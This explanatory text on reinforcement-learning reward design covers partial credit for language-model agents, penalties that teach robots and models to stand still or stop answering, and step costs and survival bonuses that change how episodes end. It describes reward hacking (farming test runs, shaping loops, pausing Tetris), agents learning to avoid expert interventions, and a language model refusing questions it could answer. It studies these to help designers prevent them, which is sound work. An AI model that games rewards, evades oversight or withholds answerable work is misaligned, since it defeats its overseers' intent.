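A bonus for exploration can cause a similar problem. Some designers reward an agent for encountering things it cannot predict, so that it will explore unfamiliar parts of its environment. Normally this bonus runs out as the agent learns to predict what it sees. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent moved through a simulated maze containing a screen that showed random images. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never ran out, and the agent could become "addicted" to watching the screen. Forbes and colleagues also mention a programmer who later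 ran into a version of this problem unintentionally while training an agent to play Pokémon.

An agent can keep collecting a novelty bonus by staying in front of a screen that shows something new on every step. The bonus normally runs out as the agent's surroundings become familiar, but the screen keeps renewing it. The agent doesn't have to undo anything or walk back to a checkpoint to collect it again.

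### Partial credit for language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents, like designers of robots, add bonuses because the agent may almost never complete the task by chance. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails and scores 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

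Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for repairing a bug, and the designer adds 0.1 each for editing a file, running the tests and submitting a change. Eight attempts that all fail to repair the bug may now have different scores, from 0 to 0.3. These differences give the model something to learn from again, but they reflect only how many of the three actions each attempt included. Training therefore teaches the model to edit, test and submit every time. Once it does, every failed attempt scores 0.3 and the differences disappear again, possibly before the model has repaired a single bug.

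The problem would be worse if the designer rewarded every test run instead of only the first. Ten runs would then earn as much reward as a repair, and the model could keep running tests until the episode ended. This is the checkpoint problem again, except that the model does not have to step away before collecting the next bonus.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives advice based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. If the model then starts to exploit a reward with several parts, Verma recommends making the reward depend on whether the answer is correct. In one failure described in the book, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, Verma suggests first checking the components of the reward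 and auditing what the model is doing.

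## How do penalties for action, effort and collisions teach an agent to do nothing?

Designers often penalize an agent for wasting energy, moving jerkily or hitting obstacles. The agent can usually avoid all of these penalties by standing still. If standing still earns more reward than its clumsy first attempts at the task, training will teach it to do nothing.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and earns a reward G when it succeeds. Let C be the average total of the penalties the agent incurs during an attempt, counting both successes and failures. The attempt is then worth pG − C on average. If doing nothing earns 0, the attempt is worth making only if

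pG > C.

A robot might earn 100 points for crossing a narrow beam. Early in training, it crosses 5% of the time and incurs 20 points in penalties per attempt, so an attempt is worth 5 − 20 = −15 points on average. With the best possible policy, it would cross 90% of the time and incur 15 points in penalties, so an attempt would be worth 90 − 15 = 75. The robot needs practice to get that good, but each attempt that scores below zero leads training to make further attempts less likely.

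The table shows what happens when the designer multiplies all the penalties by a weight.

| Penalty weight | Beginner's attempt | Best robot's attempt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 87 | Trying is worthwhile from the start |
| 1 | −15 | 75 | Standing still is a learning trap |
| 7 | −135 | −15 | Standing still is the best policy |

The trap exists for penalty weights between 0.25 and 6, where standing still is the best policy only among those an agent can easily reach early in training. Above 6, standing still is the best policy overall, so the designer has to change the reward.

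If doing nothing earns W instead of 0, the condition for making the attempt becomes pG − C > W. For the robot arm that did not let go of its brick, W was the reward for holding it.

The designer can tell a trap from a true optimum by calculating the best policy and comparing it with what the agent learned. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) does this on a small grid with a goal and some pits, where students edit the rewards. When the reward for falling into a pit was +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. Value iteration, which calculates the best achievable return from the known rules of the grid, showed that going to the goal was worth 6.38 and going to a pit only about 4.0. The rewards therefore still favored the goal, but the agent went to the pit because it had found it first.

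The same comparison works for an agent that stands still. In tasks too large for value iteration, finding one policy that moves and scores higher under the same reward is enough to prove that standing still is suboptimal. Failing to find one doesn't prove that standing still is optimal, because the search may also have gotten stuck on a suboptimal policy.

### The mountain car

MountainCarContinuous is a practice task in the software library Gym and its successor, Gymnasium. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The engine adds at most 0.0015 to the car's speed per step, while gravity takes away 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope, so the car cannot drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to build momentum.

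In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses a push *a* between −1 and 1 at each step and loses 0.1 × *a*² in reward. Reaching the goal earns 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 999 steps. The table compares several behaviors, with and without discounting.

| Behaviour | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Push at random between −1 and 1, never arrive | −33.3 | −3.3 |
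| Full throttle throughout, never arrive | −99.9 | −10.0 |
| Full throttle, arrive on step 500 | 50.0 | −9.3 |
| Full throttle, arrive on step 100 | 90.0 | 30.6 |

Without discounting, any policy that reliably reaches the goal beats doing nothing, because even the penalties for 999 steps at full throttle total slightly less than 100. But an agent that has not yet reached the goal has encountered only the outcomes in the top three rows, where pushing less always scores better, so it can get stuck doing nothing.

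Discounting makes doing nothing harder to unlearn. At γ = 0.99, a run at full throttle scores better than doing nothing only if it reaches the goal within 239 steps. An agent that happens to reach the goal after 500 steps gets a return of −9.3, which is worse than doing nothing, so even this success favors staying still.

The task's designers expected this problem. Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent which doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that it is better not to move. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) calls the reward "deceptive" for this reason and reports that DDPG, a common learning algorithm for continuous actions, failed on the task. Its own method first tries a wide variety of behaviours without regard to reward, then trains DDPG on the recorded experience, so that DDPG can learn from a recorded success that moving can bring more reward than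 staying still.

Another comparison confirms that an agent can get stuck doing nothing on this task even though a better policy exists. In *PC-PG* (2020), the algorithm PPO quickly learned to do nothing and never recovered. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, PPO solved the task in only some runs. The paper's own algorithm, which seeks out parts of the environment it has not covered, found a good policy in all five runs.

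A beginner's chance of success also depends on how it explores, so the same reward can teach one agent to do nothing and have little effect on another. If the agent picks a new random push at every step, the pushes mostly cancel out. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) uses the same car physics and reports that random full-throttle pushes, each held for ten steps, reach the goal region in 72% of episodes. If that rate held over Gymnasium's 999 steps, these attempts would on average do at least as well as doing nothing, provided the successful ones took no more than about 611 steps on average.

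Shaping can also keep an agent from learning to do nothing. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) reports that trained cars ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. It then adds a shaping reward whose potential depends on both the state and the action, and favours pushing in the direction the car is already moving. With the best version of this shaping, the car reached the goal in every trial. A potential based only on horizontal distance to the goal is less suitable, because the car has to back away from the goal to gain speed.

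### Robots that stand still

Designers of walking robots add many penalties because a gait that works in simulation can damage a real machine. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at a commanded velocity. They observed that the robot could learn to ignore the reward for following the command and stand still, because standing still kept several penalties low at once.

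A robot that stands still in its starting pose incurs almost none of the penalties, which apply to sliding feet, moving feet that stay too low, tilting, jerky commands, power use and joints that leave their starting angles. It also keeps part of the reward for following the command, because that reward is proportional to e^(−error²). A robot that stands still earns 91% of the maximum when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second, 37% at 1 metre per second and 11% at 1.5 metres per second. In the published set-up, training begins with slow commands, so a motionless robot would at first lose very little.

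Aractingi and colleagues fixed this by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to follow commands any way it can, then refines its gait as the penalties grow. In the beam example, this is like starting with a penalty weight low enough that even a beginner's attempts are worthwhile.

Across three training runs per version, robots trained with the schedule reached a higher final reward and differed little from run to run. Those trained without it satisfied the penalties but followed the commands poorly. Robots trained with no penalties followed the commands fully and violated the penalties. These results fit the explanation, but they are averages and do not show how many robots ended up motionless.

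A schedule of this kind can help only if walking is still better than standing once the penalties reach full weight. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight of the power penalty from 0 to 10, the robot's power use at top speed fell from 17.7 to 7.7 watts and its velocity error grew from 0.079 to 0.198 metres per second. Above 10, they report, the reward is "ill-defined" and training fails. However, they also list a robot trained at a weight of 20 that was still walking, since its error was only 0.275 metres per second at a commanded speed of 1.5. The reported failure is therefore not clear evidence that standing still had become the best policy.

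The risk of falling can have the same effect as a penalty on effort. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. When they rewarded it only for tracking the commanded velocity, it stopped in front of the obstacles and never crossed.

Their published weights allow a rough estimate of how often the robot had to succeed at crossing for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the command is to walk straight ahead, a robot that stands upright and still earns 3.1 per step: 2 for not turning and 1.1 for its posture. A robot that walks as commanded earns another 2, for a total of 5.1. If a fall ends the episode and the robot would otherwise walk on safely after crossing, crossing is better only when its chance of success is above 3.1/5.1, or about 61%. A motionless robot may also earn part of the velocity reward, as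 Solo12 did, which would raise the threshold.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 per step whenever the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. This raises the reward for walking to 6.6 and lowers the threshold to 47%. Because the range is wide, the robot can also slow down to place its feet without losing the bonus. Their finished robot crossed the stepping stones and the beam in 99.9% of simulated trials. They report comparisons with other parts of the system removed, but none without the bonus, so the only evidence that the bonus stopped the halting is their account of the training.

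### Robots that wait until the last moment

Penalties can also teach an agent to put off acting. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. The robot earned its main reward only during the last second, for being near the target. Penalties for high torques, sudden movements and collisions applied throughout and were larger when it walked. The robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment.

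Discounting causes the robot to delay, because the main reward arrives at the same time whether it sets off early or late, but later penalties count for less. Suppose the robot takes 250 steps before the reward begins, has to cover a fixed distance, and incurs a penalty at each step proportional to the square of its speed. Without discounting, it minimizes the total penalty by walking at a constant speed. With discounting, it does so by increasing its speed by a factor of 1/γ at every step. At γ = 0.99, the robot finishes about 12 times as fast as it started and uses 48% more energy than at a constant speed. If walking also incurs a fixed penalty per step, the robot should stand still for a while first.

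This is the best policy for the reward as the algorithm computes it, so better exploration would not change it. Rudin and colleagues write that real energy use should be optimised without discounting, but that their algorithm needs a discount factor below 1 to stay stable. They therefore added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot is more than half a metre from the target and moving slower than 0.1 metres per second.

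Early in training, the robot also earned a reward for moving toward the target, because the main reward was too rare to learn from. This extra reward stopped once the robot was earning half the maximum reward for the main task, so it did not directly affect the final behaviour.

### Language models that stop answering

Developers of language models use penalties to discourage made-up facts. Under one common rule, the model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If it is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ. This is positive when

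p > λ/(1 + λ),

which is the break-even condition again. With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with this rule can make a model stop answering questions it would get right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of factual questions it usually got right and others it usually got wrong, then tested it on 500 other questions of the first kind. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

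Suppose half the questions have a 95% chance of a correct answer and the other half a 20% chance, with λ = 4. Answering an easy question earns 0.75 on average and answering a hard one earns −3, so answering everything earns an average of −1.125 per question. Answering nothing earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.375. But the same parts of the network influence the decision to answer both kinds of question, so each penalty on a hard question also makes the model less willing to answer easy ones. The model learns to stay silent on both kinds faster than it learns to tell them apart.

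Che and colleagues checked this with a control run in which the rewards for hard questions did not affect training. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

The model then has trouble recovering, because it learns only from answers it gives. If it answers with probability q, the training signal for answering is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is one half, but only 0.00002 at the level the model had reached by step 8000. Developers usually add a second term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull also contains the factor q(1 − q), which shrinks as the model stops answering. In a larger version with 7 billion parameters, the silence lasted for about 6000 steps before most of the answers returned.

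During such a collapse, the average reward rises towards 0 because the model makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The reward curve alone would look like steady improvement, but the share of questions that the model answers would show the problem immediately.

### Penalties without a reward for success

If the training reward includes nothing for success, G is 0 and no attempt that risks a penalty can break even. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *RLVP* by training the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language that checks each step of a proof. The theorems came from miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Li and Shi trained the model three times with each of five rewards and kept everything else the same.

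| Training signal | Result in three runs |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid proof step | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Credit for progress towards the proof | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Credit for progress, only if the proof eventually succeeds | Kept proving theorems in all three, most consistently |
| Penalty for each failed step, plus credit for progress | Collapsed in two, perfect in one |
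| Penalty for each failed step and nothing else | Collapsed to almost zero in all three |

Li and Shi call this collapse an "inaction trap", but in the last row inaction is the true optimum of the training reward, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors and gets the highest possible score. The mixed results in the row above look more like a learning trap, since one run reached perfect proofs under the same reward. Because each signal had three runs and the results varied a lot between them, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which signals avoid collapse.

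Adding a reward for success does not help until the model first succeeds. Suppose GRPO compares four failed attempts at a hard problem, and each error subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The attempts contain 3, 2, 1 and 0 errors, so they score −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. Training makes the attempt with no errors more likely, and that may be the one where the model did nothing.

Li and Shi therefore recommend keeping the reward for success, penalising specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, and giving credit for the correct alternative. They also start with a few demonstrations of good behaviour, so the model can earn that credit early. With this approach, a model doing command-line tasks issued harmful commands 0.66 times per episode instead of 3.71. It took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. It solved about 10% of the tasks, compared with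 12% without the penalties, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The choice of rules still matters. When Li and Shi trained a model on airline customer service with general rules, such as confirming before taking an action, it stopped taking the risky actions altogether within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this collapse. A model has to follow those rules to complete the task, so rewarding it for following them also leads it towards completing the task.

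### Bonuses against freezing

Some designers reward movement to discourage an agent from standing still. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to get out of narrow dead ends. It earned 500 for reaching the exit and lost 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. At every step it also earned one reward for moving towards the exit and another equal to |v| + |ω|, where v is its speed and ω its rate of turning. Xiong and colleagues included the second reward to discourage freezing.

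The test results suggest that freezing was a danger. The trained car escaped from 71.85% of unfamiliar dead ends and touched obstacles an average of 5.14 times per attempt. If each contact costs 100, as in training, then pG is about 359 and C is about 514. Without the movement bonuses, and ignoring discounting, the trained car would have scored better by never moving.

The bonus creates a new problem because it doesn't depend on where the car goes. A robot that can turn on the spot could collect |ω| by spinning forever. Xiong and colleagues' car steers like an ordinary car and can't do this, but it could drive in circles or, in a tight space, rock back and forth with its wheels fully turned. The published steering formula gives a turning rate of 3.58 radians per second at the car's top speed of 1 metre per second, so the car would earn 4.58 per step whether it drove forwards or backwards.

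Without discounting, rocking for a full 500-step episode would earn about 2,290, far more than the 500 for escaping. The values are closer with the discount factor that Xiong and colleagues use in training, γ = 0.99. Rocking for the whole episode is then worth about 455, while driving straight to the exit in 68 steps, the average length of a successful escape, is worth about 354. An escape with hard turning all the way could be worth about 480.

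Xiong and colleagues report no rocking or circling. They attribute the failures to very tight or irregular dead ends, where the car commits to the wrong turn too early. The reward doesn't prevent the exploit, though, and a longer training run or a higher discount factor would make it more likely.

Chen and colleagues' speed bonus for the humanoid is harder to exploit. The robot has to move forward at roughly the commanded speed to earn it, and walking in circles on safe ground would lose it reward for turning and for facing the wrong way. Rudin and colleagues' penalty for stalling gives a robot no reward to collect by moving about, since the most it can gain is to avoid the penalty. However, a penalty at every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode if it can.

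### Do the penalties belong in the base reward?

One could object that energy use and damage are real costs. The penalties would then belong in the base reward, and an agent that refuses to act would be weighing costs and benefits correctly.

Some penalties measure real harm. A phone agent that calls customers at night does harm even if it resolves their problem, and a reward for the outcome alone would not count that harm. If a designer has weighted such harms accurately and the best possible policy is still to do nothing, the task is not worth doing. But this justifies inaction only when inaction is the best policy. In the mountain car task, the base reward includes a penalty for energy use and still favours climbing the hill. PPO stopped anyway because it never learned how to climb.

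Many penalties discourage behaviour that does no harm in itself. Aractingi and colleagues, for example, penalise joint movement away from the starting angles to get a natural gait. Designers can check a penalty by calculating how many penalised events cancel the reward for success. In Xiong and colleagues' reward, five collisions cancel one escape. If the designer would still prefer a car that escapes with six collisions to one that stays in the dead end, the penalty is too high. A penalty can also be too low, as in driving rewards that score crashing above idling.

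Training can change the effect of even a correctly set penalty. Discounting made late effort count less for Rudin and colleagues' robot than it would in reality. GRPO can remove the effect of a penalty's size, because it usually divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Che and colleagues show that if only one attempt in a group gives an answer and the rest decline, a wrong answer gets the same negative score whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever threshold the designer intended.

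Designers should therefore count a real cost when they judge the finished agent, but the agent doesn't have to face that cost in the same form from the start of training. In Che and colleagues' repair, the model has to answer every question during training, and they estimate its confidence in each answer. The model earns reward for being correct and for having a confidence that matches how often it is right. They apply the threshold λ/(1 + λ) only after training, withholding answers whose confidence falls below it. With this method, the small model's share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

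## Why do step costs and survival bonuses change when an agent ends an episode?

An agent can escape a cost that applies on every step only by ending the episode, whereas it can avoid penalties for effort by standing still. Designers use step costs to make an agent hurry, and small bonuses for each step it survives to make it careful. Either one can change which ending is best for the agent, or whether it should end the episode at all.

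### The same constant on every step

Adding a constant k to the reward on every step of an episode that lasts T steps adds

k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. If T is the same whatever the agent does, every policy gains or loses the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives this as the condition for a harmless constant: from any given state, all possible continuations must have the same length. Tasks that never end meet it, and so do tasks with a fixed number of steps. Tasks that the agent can end often don't.

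Suppose a robot stands 20 steps from a door and one step from a hole. Going through the door gives a reward of 10, falling into the hole gives a reward of -2, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Constant added to each step | Fall into the hole at once | Wander forever | Walk to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | −100.0 | −9.9 |
| −0.1 | −2.1 | −10.0 | 6.4 |
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
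| 0.2 | −1.8 | 20.0 | 11.9 |

The robot should fall into the hole if the constant is below about −0.60, and it should wander forever if the constant is above about 0.10. Between these values, the door is best.

Part of that middle range still contains a learning trap. With a step cost c, wandering forever costs c/(1 − γ), while crashing at once costs c plus the crash penalty P. Crashing is therefore better than wandering when

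P < γc/(1 − γ).

With a penalty of 2 for falling, falling gives a higher return than wandering at any step cost above about 0.02. A robot that has not yet found the door can compare only wandering and falling, so at a step cost of 0.1 it learns to fall, even though reaching the door would give a much higher return.

Sometimes the reward includes a per-step constant that nobody chose. Designers can train a reward function on people's judgements of which of two short clips of behaviour is better. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes none of the comparisons, so the data can't determine that constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can decide whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to treat the end of an episode as a state that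 lasts forever and always has a reward of 0, which gives the learned rewards a fixed zero point.

### Crashing to stop the costs

*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports this failure in simulated agents that had to get past each other. In a single-file hallway, one agent often has to back up to let another through, and it loses reward on each step it spends doing so. When the collision penalty was too small, agents chose to collide to avoid the accumulating losses. When the penalty was too large, they kept so far from obstacles that they wouldn't enter the hallway.

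The designers gave every surviving agent a reward of at least 0.01 per step. An agent can then no longer avoid negative rewards by crashing. But all actions that would have scored below 0.01 now score the same, so the agent gets no immediate signal about which is worse.

Hao's robot arm, which has to reach a target behind two pillars, may have had the same problem. With a step cost of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted step costs of wandering forever add up to 5. The collision penalty is 0.2. If a collision ended the episode, an arm that crashed on its first step would lose only 0.25, including the step cost.

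The 100-step limit would reduce the 5 to about 3.2, which is still far more than 0.25. The penalty for distance from the target makes waiting even worse. An agent beside the first pillar is roughly 0.3 metres from the target, so waiting there forever would bring a total penalty of about 35.

In preliminary runs where collisions did end the episode, Hao found that arms trained without a penalty for coming close to the pillars collided in 100% of training episodes. Hao calls this "a failure to learn" and does not attribute it to the step cost. Arms that reached the target with this reward received an average of 3.27, mostly from the success bonus of 5, so crashing was not the best policy under the published coefficients. At most, the arithmetic supports the idea that the arms got stuck on a worse policy while learning.

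Another possible explanation is the layout of the task. For every target Hao used, the straight line from the starting position passes through at least one pillar. The rewards for getting closer lead the arm along that line, and if the first contact ends the episode, the arm never experiences what lies beyond. This could happen even if waiting carried no penalty. Removing only the step cost would not show which explanation is right, because the distance penalty would still accumulate. A better test would be to keep collisions terminal and raise their penalty well above 35, so that crashing no longer reduced the arm's total penalty.

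Without the success bonus, crashing could have become the best policy. Hao also trained arms on a reward with only the distance penalty, the collision penalty and the step cost, and those that reached the target scored an average of −2.27. An arm that hit a pillar on its third step, while still about 0.4 metres from the target, would score about −1.55. If that collision ended the episode, the arm would score higher than the average arm that reached the target.

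Hao avoided the problem by letting the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one, so touching a pillar no longer stopped the other penalties. Arms trained without the proximity penalty then reached the target without a collision in 92.5% of trials, but they passed within about a centimetre of the pillars. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 3 centimetres to 5.5 without retraining, the success rate of these arms fell to 9.5%. Arms trained with the proximity penalty kept almost 5 centimetres away and still succeeded in 89.4% of trials.

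Raising the collision penalty to 5 or 10 helped much less, with success rates of 8.8% and 18.0% at the larger radius. Those runs do not show whether a larger penalty would have stopped the original crashing, because collisions no longer ended the episode.

### Staying alive instead of finishing

A survival bonus b creates the opposite incentive. An agent that never finishes collects b/(1 − γ). One that walks to a goal worth G also collects the bonus on the way, so its distance from the goal drops out of the comparison, and finishing is better when

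G > γb/(1 − γ).

Suppose an agent earns a survival bonus of 1 on every step, including the one that reaches the goal and ends the episode. Reaching the goal then returns more than surviving forever only if the goal reward exceeds 99 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, or 999 at γ = 0.999.

A survival bonus is safer in tasks where no goal ends the episode. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a humanoid robot a constant reward at each step to discourage it from ending episodes early and to keep its total reward positive. If only a fall or a time limit can end the episode, the robot can't collect more of the bonus by delaying a goal. The bonus can still encourage the robot to stand motionless, since it collects the bonus without moving.

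People who train an agent by rewarding it themselves can create a survival bonus without meaning to, because they tend to give more praise than criticism. An agent that plans ahead may then collect more reward by prolonging the task than by completing it. Making the task never end removes this incentive. But Knox and Stone (2014) found that mostly positive human reward caused problems even in such tasks when their algorithm updated its value estimates more often for states near the agent. One possible reason is that the agent finds a nearby loop of praised actions before it has learned the value of states farther away.

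*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that paused *Tetris* just before it would have lost. The program used neither reinforcement learning nor a deliberate survival bonus, though it is often cited as an example of an agent avoiding an ending. Murphy recorded himself playing a Nintendo game, and the program searched the console's memory for combinations of bytes whose values tended to rise as he played, such as the score and the level number. It then tried many sequences of button presses and chose those that made these values rise.

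In *Tetris*, the program dropped pieces quickly and never completed a line. Murphy suggests it did this because placing a piece earns a few points. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. It could do this only because Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the menus, which added that button to the moves the program could copy.

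Some of the values the program had learned to increase appeared to be counters that go up every frame. The program also paused *Bubble Bobble*, and Murphy thinks the paused game probably still registered as modest progress because a memory location used to play the music kept advancing. If the same was true in *Tetris*, those counters acted as an accidental survival bonus. The program resumed *Bubble Bobble* after about a thousand frames, once its random search found a promising sequence of moves. It had little chance of finding one in *Tetris* because the screen was almost full.

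### A theorem about negative rewards

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves what happens in the extreme case of an agent that knows exactly how its environment responds to each action and maximises its expected discounted reward. The agent dies when the environment stops sending it observations and rewards, so death has a value of exactly 0.

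If all rewards are bounded and negative, an agent will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available, because death is worth 0 and every alternative is worth less. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids certain death as long as some other action is worth more than 0. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

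A small step cost doesn't make falling the best policy for the robot near the hole, because falling gives a reward of -2 and reaching the door gives +10. In the theorem, by contrast, death has no penalty of its own and no positive reward offsets the negative ones. The reversal also depends on death's reward staying at 0 while the others shift. If the designer modeled death as a state the agent stays in and shifted its reward by the same amount, the agent's preferences would not change.

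Martin and colleagues show that an agent that must learn about its environment during a single life can behave differently from most reinforcement learning agents, which train over many episodes and observe what follows a crash. Each time the single-life agent survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, because it can never observe its own death. They also suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device by leading an agent to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

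### Stops that are not part of the task

Learning algorithms give the end of an episode a value of 0, so they count no reward after the last step. This is correct when a robot has fallen into a hole, but not when someone has interrupted the training.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert could stop an agent during training. The researchers set the added reward to zero throughout, so the agent received no penalty for being stopped. It still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. When the expert stopped it, the agent lost the rewards it would otherwise have collected later, and this loss outweighed everything else. If those later rewards had been negative, the agent would have had a reason to get itself stopped.

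The repair is to treat the stop as a truncation, which means that the algorithm ends the episode but still counts the estimated value of continuing, V(s′). If the penalty for the expert's intervention is e, the algorithm learns from −e + γV(s′) instead of −e alone.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that only help with training. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains. If it isn't, the algorithm should add the estimated value of continuing, as with the interrupted agent. For the robot that wanders at a step cost of 0.1, adding this estimate changes the value of the last step before the limit from −0.1 to −0.1 + 0.99 × (−10), or about −10. Without it, the algorithm underestimates the total penalty for wandering.

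### Rewards for stopping

Designers can also reward or penalize the ending itself. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model creates an image, then checks and repairs it over several rounds until it declares the image done. In the main version, the model lost 0.5 for stopping with a wrong image and earned only the reward for the image's quality for stopping with a correct one. So unless the model was certain that an image was right, it could gain by continuing to repair it.

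The researchers then added a bonus for stopping with a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. With these changes, stopping broke even when the model was 50% confident that the image was correct, down from 100%. The model began to stop too early. Its final accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and in 112 of its 116 failures it had declared a wrong image done. The comparison used one training run for each version, so the three-point drop is weak evidence, but stopping too early is the type of failure a lower threshold would produce.

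A potential function can reward stopping without the designer noticing. If the last state has a non-zero potential, the end term of the telescoping sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), stays in the return. In Grześ's two-goal example, this term led the agent to the wrong goal, and it can also lead an agent to stop too soon.

Suppose the robot near the hole has no step cost, and the designer sets the potential Φ to 200 minus the number of steps to the door. The starting point and the hole are both 20 steps from the door, so Φ is 180 at each of them and 200 at the door.

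| Policy | Base reward alone | Last state keeps its potential | Last state has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | 8.3 | −8.2 | −171.7 |
| Fall into the hole | −2.0 | −3.8 | −182.0 |
| Wander forever | 0.0 | −180.0 | −180.0 |

In the middle column, falling into the hole is the best policy. The door has a higher potential, but the robot reaches it 19 steps later than it would reach the hole, so discounting reduces the door's potential to 163.6, below the hole's 178.2.

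The designer may have added the 200 only to keep the potential positive, but it acts as a step cost. Adding a constant K to Φ changes the shaping reward on each ordinary step by γK − K = −(1 − γ)K, which is −2 here. Setting the last potential to 0 corrects this, because the robot then loses more on its final step if it stops early, and this loss exactly cancels what it saves in step costs. The door is again better than the hole by 10.3, as under the base reward. Without the correction, the shaping changes the best policy in this example once K exceeds about 175.

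In earlier work, Grześ had proposed setting the final shaping reward, rather than the final potential, to 0. This does not work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum, where it can cause the same problem. Giving every goal the same non-zero potential would also be safe without discounting, because the extra term would be the same however the agent reached a goal, but with discounting the agent could still change the term by arriving earlier or later.

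Some designers deliberately accept the distortion. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers giving up the guarantee of an unchanged policy to learn faster, and shows that its complete procedure still converges to the optimal policy. A non-zero final potential isn't safe in general outside that procedure.

Grześ's rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit, but the last potential then depends on how the algorithm handles the stop. If the algorithm counts nothing after the limit, the last potential should be 0. If it adds the estimated value of continuing, the state should keep its usual potential, because the estimate already includes the next step's subtraction of that potential. Setting it to 0 as well would subtract it twice.

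## Can an exploitable shaping term be found before training?

A designer could have predicted most of the exploits described so far by arithmetic before training. These calculations don't involve a learning algorithm, so poor exploration cannot explain a bad result.

### Searching for profitable loops

The simplest check is to list the loops an agent might repeat, such as stepping back and forth, bumping into a wall or standing still, and add up R + F around each one. Loops are easy to overlook, so in a small task it is better to have a program search all of them. The program treats each state as a point and each possible move as an arrow labelled with its reward, then finds the loop with the highest average reward per step. Richard Karp published an efficient algorithm for this in 1978.

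Suppose a robot must go from room 1 through room 2 to room 3 and leave by the exit there. Each move between rooms has a base reward of −1, and leaving gives 20 and ends the episode. The designer adds 2 for each move towards room 3 and, with the bicycle example in mind, subtracts 2 for each move back. But a chute also leads from room 3 straight down to room 1, and the designer forgot to give it a shaping penalty.

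| Loop | Base reward per lap | Shaping reward per lap | Total per lap | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, room 2, back to room 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Room 2, room 3, back to room 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Room 1, room 2, room 3, chute to room 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |

A designer who checked only the back-and-forth loops would have approved this shaping term, but the search finds the loop through the chute, which gains 1 per lap. At γ = 0.99, riding the chute forever is worth about 34.0 from room 1, while leaving by the exit is worth about 21.6. The robot earns more by staying unless the exit gives more than about 32.7. Subtracting 4 for the chute, because it undoes two steps of progress, brings the lap total to −3, the same as under the base reward.

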